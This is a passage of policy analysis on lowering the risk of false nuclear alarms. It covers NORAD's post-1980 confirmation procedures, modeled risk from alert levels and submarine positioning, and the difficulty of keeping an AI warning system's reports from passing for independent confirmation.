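NORAD made similar changes after June 1980. It stopped using the attack format for test messages, so a faulty test message was less likely to look like a warning. Its commander began to release all outgoing warning messages. Under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their bombers. A military using AI could likewise require evidence from a source other than the AI system before anyone prepares to use force.

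The main drawback of separate checks is that they take time. Barrett and colleagues estimate that Russian leaders facing an apparent attack by land-based missiles would most likely have 16 minutes to decide if one kind of sensor is enough, and 11 if they wait for a second kind. For missiles from a nearby submarine, they would have almost no time in either case. A rule that delays the response to a false alarm also delays the response to a real attack, so it makes a miss more dangerous.

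The changes in deployment that Barrett and colleagues modeled could offset some of this drawback. Keeping both countries' missile submarines further away cut the median yearly risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, and lowering both countries' alert levels half the time cut it to 0.5 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) goes further and argues for taking missiles off high alert, saying that keeping them on it brings no appreciable security benefit. But the modeled benefit of lowering alert levels half the time assumes that neither side can detect when the other has done so. If only one side learned to detect this, it might be tempted to strike first.

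Limits on an AI system's actions are also easier to enforce than limits on its influence. Software can block an unconfirmed warning from reaching a bomber base, but it can't stop a commander from believing what the system reported. If the commander then accepts weak evidence as confirmation, the report meets the requirement for confirmation without a real second check. The pressure to do this is greatest in a crisis, when waiting seems most dangerous.
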